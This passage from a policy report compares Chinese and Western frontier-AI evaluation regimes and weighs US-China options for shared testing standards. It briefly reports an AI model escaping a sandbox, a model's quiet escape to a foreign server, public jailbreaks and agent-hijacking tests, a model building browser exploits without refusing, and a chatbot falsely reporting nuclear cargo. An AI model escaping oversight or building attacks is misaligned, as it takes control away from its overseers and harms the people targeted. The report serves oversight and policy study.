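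No Chinese rule requires a developer to publish a frontier framework or dangerous-capability results, and the lack of a legal duty matters a great deal. According to the index, five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Mistral is a counterexample, because it is based in the European Union and still came last. A law probably helps most when companies expect someone to enforce it.

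Several people at the Shanghai conference blamed a shortage of computing power. They told Graylin that laboratories with few chips are more likely to cut corners on testing, and that the United States would allow China more chips if it really cared about safety. The speakers had a motive to say this, since Chinese companies want the export controls lifted. The argument is reasonable for tests that need a lot of computing power, such as running an agent for days on a simulated network. It does not explain the lack of a framework, which a few people can write on ordinary computers. Moonshot, which is also short of chips, still found enough computing power to train a second version of its model for comparison.

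Competition among open-weight developers can discourage long testing before release. It also gives companies a reason to publish what their models can do, but much less reason to publish how easily someone can get past the safeguards. Chinese laboratories earn little from text models at home and increasingly depend on foreign users, many of whom choose a model because it is new, cheap and free to download. A long delay for testing could send these users to a rival. A high hacking score helps advertise a model to security firms, and Z.ai published its scores alongside an offer to help defenders. But publishing a dangerous result could also attract attention from Washington, where officials have been considering how to regulate open models.

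## Chinese and Western assessment compared

China requires every public chatbot to pass a test before launch, which no Western government does. Western governments and independent evaluators instead examine a few of the most capable models, often testing directly whether they can hack or help with weapons. European law requires such testing, US review is officially voluntary, and Britain relies on companies' cooperation.

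### European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, so officials may hear of a model months before its release.

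The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Code names four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model, and they usually have to bring in outside evaluators.

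The Commission does not approve models in advance. It can demand access to a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these powers to start in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. SB 53 does not give state officials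 the power to block a release.

The revenue threshold exempts some Chinese developers from most of these duties. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). At that pace, Z.ai would not pass the $500 million threshold until 2028.

New York has also passed frontier-model legislation. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

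### The federal review in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". But the order also tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to work with other agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, as Just Security describes. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and so qualify for government review before release.

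In August, leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework for these reviews. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration would not publish it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still secret in mid-October.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government gets 30 days to review a model, during which the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither condition clearly. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models.

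A developer may learn little from the review. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, points out that officials will share results only "as appropriate" and that a developer has little chance to contest its model's designation. Tech Policy Press sensibly suggests that officials could keep the test questions secret but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether the review applied to them.

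It is doubtful that the system is fully voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and notes that the order itself rules out mandatory licensing. The centre often criticises Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

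Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The US government's unclassified testing centre, CAISI, therefore became CAISSI, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.

CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements and concentrates on "demonstrable risks". Its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on CAISSI's draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a system improves a person's ability to do something. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would need this kind of measurement for its biological red line.

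### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studies cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as loss of control. It tests some models before release by agreement with their developers, and has done so jointly with its American counterpart. It can tell a company or a minister that a model is dangerous but cannot keep the model off the market.

A company can therefore legally refuse early access. The institute can still test a public service or downloadable weights, but any warning would come after people had started using the model.

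### Company frameworks scored on 65 criteria

Western regulators rely heavily on documents that developers write about themselves. To measure how much developers promise in these documents, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, most of them American, on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

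| Part of the framework | Median | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The largest gap is in governance, although closing it needs no new science. A company can appoint an executive responsible for risk or have internal auditors check its safety work, as banks do. But the median score for having such an executive was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

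All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, or state that the company "may consider" a pause. On loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

These scores should be treated with some caution. The study's ideal framework comes largely from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's own authors, so companies that see risk management differently will score poorly. The scores also reflect written commitments, and a company with excellent safety staff could have a poor document, or the reverse. Some companies have revised their frameworks since the study came out in 2025.

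Vague frameworks weaken SB 53 in particular. A prosecutor can check whether a company kept a promise to stop development when a model completes a named hacking test, but almost any decision may comply with a promise to take "appropriate" measures. A developer worried about fines therefore has a reason to promise less.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some American companies now let outsiders see much more than their published documents. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential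 information and ask for delays.

Such access matters because some dangers do not show in a finished product. An evaluator who can talk to staff and read internal records may learn that a model escaped a sandbox or that managers overruled a safety team, which they could not learn by questioning the public chatbot.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such work. Level 1 was the best existing practice in January 2026. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. METR's access to Anthropic sounds closer to level 2 than to level 1, though its value will depend on what the six people ask to see and what Anthropic redacts.

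The arrangements are still contractual. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. Evaluators cannot order a company to delay a model, though a critical report could embarrass it into doing so.

### Western government tests of Chinese models

Foreign governments do not send testers to Chinese developers, but they can test most of the leading Chinese models without permission because the models are free to download. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done so since 2025.

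| Model | Report | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Overall ability similar to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier |
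| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | Well behind the best American models at hacking |

(The DeepSeek result comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which also covers censorship, and the K2 Thinking result from CAISI's report on that model. NIST also lists a publication on GLM-5.3.)

For the V4 Pro report, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

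CAISI converts the abilities into points on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14 (10 to the power of 460/400), so GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is only about two months behind. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, close to GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

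DeepSeek's model probably scored lower on the private test because that test is better at separating strong models from very strong ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, shows almost the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, so the gap is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained its model on the public questions.

The eight-month estimate is less precise than it sounds. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, and other weights would give a different lag. It also measured cyber ability with a single benchmark and estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

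#### Refusing a question and refusing a job

The GLM-5.2 report is more useful for judging safeguards. CAISI sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and the model refused most of them, even when the requests used public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks in which an agent had to build a working attack on a web browser's software, and the model never refused in up to 300 turns per task.

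The requests had an obvious criminal purpose, while the tasks looked like ordinary security work. A model can therefore do well on a list of forbidden questions, the format of China's filing test, and still build attacks for users who don't reveal a criminal purpose.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

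In its comparison of safeguards, CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its public service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. This is an appropriate way to test what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, but it doesn't reliably show which company runs the safer chatbot.

#### The joint test of Kimi K3

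Moonshot released K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that the two governments could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

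K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is a small sample, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and the testers had built in an attack route.

ExploitBench scores 16 achievements, starting with easier ones such as making the program crash, so K3 scored 32% without ever running code of its choice. The set-up also affects the scores. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, a difference larger than the stated sampling error, so a gap of two or three points between models in different reports means very little.

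#### How far to trust the tester

NIST tasks CAISI with assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. That mandate gives the centre an interest in finding Chinese models inferior, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. All the model assessments that NIST lists for 2026 are of Chinese models, so the public learns much less about what the centre finds in American ones.

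The reports do not read like propaganda, however. CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks and called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. British participation also makes the K3 result more credible.

### The systems side by side

The table compares what each government requires or does. Voluntary Chinese tests and company frameworks are left out.

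| | China | EU | California | US federal government | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | Launch of a public service that could influence opinion | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations | Release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | NSA designation of a closed model, or CAISSI's choice | Agreement with the developer, or the institute's choice |
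| Who runs it | The developer, then CAC officials | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer | Several agencies | UK AISI |
| Access for officials | The service, plus training details on request | The model and its code on demand | Documents only | The model, by agreement | The model, by agreement |
| Risks covered | 31, mostly about content | Weapons, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, loss of control | Mainly cyber; CAISSI adds biology and chemistry | Cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control |
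| What counts as failure | Over 10% bad answers in the developer's test; officials' pass mark is secret | A risk the developer cannot show to be acceptable | Breaking the law's duties or the developer's own framework | Secret | No pass mark |
| Who can stop a release | The CAC | The Commission, by ordering restriction or withdrawal | Nobody under SB 53 | Officially nobody, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | Nobody at the institute |
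| What officials or developers publish | Names of approved services | Summaries, where needed | Frameworks and model reports | Little, except on Chinese models | Selected results |

Only China has published a numerical pass mark, but it applies to how often a model gives bad answers, not how dangerous the model is. Western governments test for danger more directly but have not said what score would be too high.

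### One hacking model in four systems

Suppose a large company that operates in all four places trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and finds that the model can break into a well-defended network by itself. The company uses the model internally for three months, then launches it as a public chatbot and publishes the weights a month later.

**China** would not require a test during the three months the model stayed internal. Before launch, the company would run the filing test, and CAC officials would ask their own questions. The model could pass if it declined to write malware, because the written standard does not call for giving it a network to attack. It would not have to undergo any voluntary or research test before release, and publishing the weights would probably require no further filing.

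**The EU** would learn of the model during training, because the company must report passing 10²⁵ operations. Cyber offence is one of the Code's four risks, so a signatory would have to test for it before launch, probably with outside evaluators, and report to the AI Office. Publishing the weights would not remove these duties, since the Act's exemptions for open models do not cover models with systemic risk. The weak point is that the company would largely set the risk threshold itself. Officials who disagreed could order changes or a withdrawal, but could not recall downloaded copies.

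In **the United States**, California's SB 53 would require the company to assess catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model, send the state a summary and publish a report at launch. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack by this model might qualify because the model works alone, but the same attack by a human hacker with a model's coaching might not.

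The federal government would probably designate the model before the chatbot launch and take its 30 days. Axios reports that the framework explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted, so it would not have covered the model if the company had published the weights from the start. The exemption covers the release that is hardest to reverse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. Nobody can enforce registration on a downloaded copy.

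**Britain** would examine the model during internal use or before launch only if the company agreed. UK AISI would then test it against simulated networks, with some safeguards turned off, and would very likely find the danger. Its report could persuade the company to wait. If the company refused access, the institute could test the chatbot after launch and the weights once they were public.

The European system is the most likely to combine a relevant test with a legal power to act. The British test would probably be the most realistic, and the American one the hardest to predict. In China, the model could reach the public without any authority having measured its hacking ability.

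### Binding tests of the wrong risks

The argument against the Chinese system is that it uses its legal force to regulate content, so the hacking model described above could pass its assessment.

China's filing test includes discrimination, privacy and bad medical advice, which affect many more people today than AI-made weapons do. The NSA's hacking test covers none of them. The claim that China tests for the wrong risks is therefore too sweeping, though it is fair if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. China's voluntary and research tests do cover some catastrophic risks, but they cannot stop a release.

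The claim also exaggerates how much is binding. A developer could avoid the test by keeping a dangerous model internal, and probably also by publishing the weights without running a chatbot in China.

Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from China's experience of running mandatory registration and testing, but should not copy rules that conflict with free speech. That experience would be useful to Western officials who wanted to make dangerous-capability tests compulsory, because they would have to settle practical questions the CAC has dealt with for three years, such as who signs the report and what happens when a developer updates a model.

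### Better tests with weak legal force

The usual description of the West is roughly the reverse, that it has good frontier tests but companies can ignore them. Just Security argues that Washington's voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Companies can ignore Britain's tests too.

It is wrong about the EU, at least on paper. It also doesn't fit well with American events in June 2026, when the government removed two leading models from public access because of their abilities. Chinese authorities have not publicly done anything comparable to a frontier model.

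That episode is still a poor substitute for a law. The Commerce Department acted without a published test or threshold, so other developers could not tell what to fix. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, which makes it hard to know whether safety was its only reason for acting. A federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would add independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press.

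The best Western tests of hacking are better than China's. In these tests, governments give agents a network to attack and measure how far they get. The Western advantage is much less certain in other areas. Nobody outside the process can judge the classified NSA benchmark, CAISI's biology test did not check whether answers were right, and company frameworks offer little on loss of control.

The description also leaves out the largest gap shared by Chinese and Western assessment, which is in the rules for open weights. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for download without running a public service, only the EU and, for large enough companies, California would require the developer to assess the danger first.

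## Prospects for evaluation standards shared between China and the West

Chinese and Western testers already use some of the same tools, although no government has negotiated this. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs some of its tests on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software, and Concordia AI scores models on American benchmarks such as WMDP and CyBench. A shared standard would also need agreement on what the terms mean, how testers score answers and whose results count, which Washington and Beijing have barely started to work out.

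### Four levels of sharing

| Level | What it requires | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | Agreed definitions, for example of "refusal" or "loss of control" | Almost nothing |
| Common test methods | The same kinds of question, number of attempts and scoring rules | Sample questions and the scoring guide |
| Joint testing | Access to the same model and a way to compare results | Scores, transcripts and how skilled each side's testers are |
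| Mutual recognition | Testers both sides trust, a pass mark, and laws that accept foreign results | Enough of the testers' records for the other side to check them |

Adopting common terms would require little of either side and would let researchers compare results that are already public. Mutual recognition of test results would save developers from repeating tests in each market, but each regulator would give up some control over what reaches its own public.

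### One biology test at each level

Suppose a Chinese institute and a British one test whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous biology requests. In this hypothetical test, the model refuses 240 of 400 requests outright, gives vague, harmless answers to 120, and gives usable help with 40. A tester who counts only refusals will report a score of 60%, while one who counts all harmless responses, including refusals, will report 90%.

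Something similar has already happened with Concordia AI's and the Beijing safety institute's SOSBench results. **Common terms** would remove that source of confusion.

Common methods also require the institutes to agree on languages, jailbreak prompts and judges. Suppose each institute's judge marks 90% of the answers as harmless, and the two judges agree on 90% of the answers. Judges who marked answers at random at those rates would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The institutes should settle their scoring guide before they compare any models.

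A refusal test is fairly safe to share because nobody has to write down a correct answer, though it gives little information about what the model knows. Testing whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory would be much more useful, but this requires an answer key that neither government would want to hand over.

Joint testing is easiest with open-weight models, since each institute can run the same model on its own computers. Suppose one institute finds 90% of answers harmless and the other finds 84%, each on its own random sample of 400 requests. The 95% margin of error on that 6-point difference is about 4.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the testers should compare their settings.

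Closed models would be harder to include in a shared evaluation programme. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing could reasonably object to a programme that examined only open-weight models. Pairing each Chinese model with an American open-weight model would partly meet that objection.

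Under mutual recognition, the EU's AI Office might, for example, accept a certificate from a Chinese institute. The Office would have to know that the company had deployed the same weights and filters that the institute tested, and what happens after an update. Certification bodies in China, the United States and many other countries already accept one another's test reports for electrical goods under an international scheme. Electrical goods are an easier case because their design stays the same after the test.

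Mutual recognition also requires each side to have a rule that the certificate could satisfy. China's filing test does not require checking whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the EU has no numerical pass mark for such a check. WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, was therefore realistic to propose only that countries explore mutual recognition. His group could draft a repeatable test, but the CAC would have to agree to accept foreign results, and no Western government is known to have taken up the idea.

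### The US-China dialogue

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI. The US government issued no similar statement at first (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he expected them to start within four to eight weeks (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*).

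The US-China talks on AI took four months to start. On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's Commerce Ministry called the AI part of the meeting a first dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

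Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same agreement as a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference may be only stylistic, but "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, and a negotiator could use the term to argue that today's models are out of scope.

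In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is the closest either government has come to the second level, common methods.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI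 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

No exchange of testing methods is known to have followed. It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In a Caixin commentary of 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month. He argues that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before release.

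Linking the dialogue to trade brings in senior leaders but also exposes it to trade disputes. Michelle Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Other channels

| Channel | China's part | Output relevant to testing |
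|---|---|---|
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Not a member | Joint tests among members |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | A Chinese network | Meetings and company commitments |
| ISO and IEC committees | Full participant | Common terms and management standards |
| Singapore Consensus | Chinese researchers took part | Research priorities |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Host in Shanghai | No known tests |
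| Unofficial expert talks | Regular participant | Proposed red lines |

The institute network, launched in November 2024, has the most practical experience. In a 2025 exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Safeguards varied by language, and AI judges did not always agree with human ones. A Chinese institute would have been a useful partner for the Mandarin tests.

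Foreign institutes might first approach the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It represents Chinese experts abroad but has no regulatory power. It does no testing itself, so a joint testing exercise would have to go through a member such as CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Chinese and Western delegates already agree on texts in ISO/IEC standards committees. ISO/IEC 22989 defines basic AI terms, and ISO/IEC 42001, which China has adopted as a national standard, covers how an organisation manages AI. Audits against ISO/IEC 42001 check a company's procedures, so a company could pass and still sell a model that gives dangerous biology advice. China and other countries are drafting an international standard on generative AI risks, which could come closer to testing models if it specifies test methods.

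Researchers from China, the United States and other countries drew up the Singapore Consensus in 2025. It treats risk assessment as one of the main areas of safety research and argues that competitors can share some of this work without losing an advantage. It is a research agenda and does not set out testing procedures.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai in 2026, could eventually give its members common tests. Some people in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). American institutes are therefore unlikely to adopt any tests the organization issues.

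Unofficial talks have gone further than official ones. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed red lines, including that AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval or help build weapons of mass destruction. Governments have not yet agreed on tests for these red lines.

### Exchange between technical experts

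MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want specialists from key agencies to meet regularly and explain how each side tests for a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and failures that damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to offer a concession. They borrow from Sheehan the idea of "parallel" action, in which a country adopts a test because it finds the test useful, whatever the other country does.

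One proposed precedent is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to those who propose it, both governments already held that view and negotiated only when and how to announce it.

This plan is well suited to developing common terms and methods, since a Chinese official can copy a good American test without a treaty. It would not lead to mutual recognition, because that is by definition a binding commitment, and MacCarthy and Schonander want any later global forum to stay "rigidly non-regulatory".

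The plan also depends on who attends. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Geneva talks of May 2024 went badly because the Americans sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. Asia Society describes the Americans as generalists too. The accounts conflict, but under either, the governments should have brought more people who test models.

### Agreed red lines

Several authors want the governments to settle what AI must never do. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements to limit China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls for mutually acceptable red lines on AI in nuclear command systems because he considers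 a total ban unrealistic.

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this asks too much before the two sides have rebuilt some trust. It would also be even harder for two governments than it is for the Shanghai AI Laboratory to say where an unquantified line, such as "lowering barriers" to biological weapons, lies. Sun's nuclear red lines avoid this problem because they concern military procedures, which also means they would add nothing to the testing of commercial models.

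Red lines would still give testers something to measure. If both governments agreed that no developer should release a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, they would at least have to work out how to test for that ability.

### Joint emergency procedures

Xiao, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposes that relevant agencies name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a crisis system. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before anything goes wrong.

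A case from spring 2026 illustrates the danger. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, 王智远 (2026) retells a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Two days after the story appeared, the two governments discussed the incident channel. 王智远 suspects that the story prompted the channel, but neither government has linked the two.

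An emergency channel requires much less disclosure than a joint test, so it is the easiest proposal to start. But callers need to know when to use it. According to 王智远, the two sides have not settled who decides that an incident is a serious national security threat, and China has not named the body that would answer calls.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, lists three aims for the November round of China-US AI talks. The governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and bring more countries into the discussion. That order is sensible because the two sides could judge the same incident differently. A model's quiet escape to a foreign server could count as minor under TC260's emergency guide, while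 an American agency might want a call within the hour.

The joint or parallel scenario exercises Xiao suggests would expose such differences with little effort. Officials in both countries could grade the same ten invented incidents and compare their answers.

### Shared tools for early warning

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists early warning among the areas for cooperation. In practice, institutes in both countries could run a common set of tests on every major open-weight model within days of its release. If a model exceeded an agreed warning level, they would alert each other and the sites that host the weights.

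The Shanghai laboratory's yellow lines and Concordia AI's monitoring platform already supply much of what shared evaluation would need. Testers would not need permission to run the tests. The main weakness is that people can download and copy a model's weights before testing is finished. The tests would also miss models that companies use only internally, unless developers agreed to run the same tests before release.

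### Obstacles and possible answers

Hacking tests are the hardest to share. Realistic tests contain attack methods, and a published threshold could reveal what a government's own hackers can do. According to Asia Society, this is why the American benchmark is classified. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts still see cybersecurity as a possible area for cooperation because both countries are vulnerable. Their shared vulnerability is a good reason to warn each other about flaws in common software, but a weak reason to exchange tools that exploit those flaws.

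Shared standards may be easier to agree on for biological, chemical and nuclear risks, because neither the Chinese nor the US government wants dangerous knowledge to reach third parties. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic also developed filters together, and other developers are learning the method behind them through an industry body. Governments could similarly share the design of a safeguard while keeping the most dangerous test questions secret.

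The lack of a clear Chinese counterpart is a problem, and responsibility is also split in Washington. The Treasury leads the talks but has few AI staff, while the testing expertise is in a centre under the Commerce Department. In April 2026 the White House pushed out that centre's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Xiao's proposed technical working group could include several bodies from each country. The CAC could skip a comparison of biology scores but would have to join any talks on recognition.

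Yuyuan Tantian also reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested his state could build trust with China first, as a way around slow federal politics. California could exchange ideas on company safety frameworks, but it has no authority over classified tests or foreign policy.

Different meanings of *anquan* need not prevent agreement on a narrow test. China will not drop political content from its filing requirements, and Western governments will not endorse that content. But the two sides can name a shared test after what it measures, such as refusals of requests about pathogens, and leave "safety" out of the title. Cai also says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined unilaterally by the United States. Chinese experts would therefore have to help write the definitions from the start.

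Distrust of each other's motives is a deeper problem. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, and Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. Even support for the talks can add to suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value the talks for insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade Congress, but it also gives Chinese laboratories a reason to share less.

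Reproducible tests reduce the need for trust between China and the West. If both sides can download the model and run the same code, either can soon expose a false score. This does not work for closed models, which testers would need the right to inspect, or for secret questions, which a third party would need to hold.

American pressure on third countries could also split the field. The US testing centre has a mandate to promote American standards, and MacCarthy and Schonander mention an idea raised at the G7 for a US-led coalition on AI rules. There is little public evidence so far that Washington has told a partner not to test models with China, but a small country that relies on American chips may decide not to risk joint testing.

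Xiao recommends meetings in third countries, partly because Chinese and American researchers worry that taking part could make future travel harder. A host country such as Singapore could run a joint test on its own computers and give both sides the results at the same time.

### China's proposed export controls

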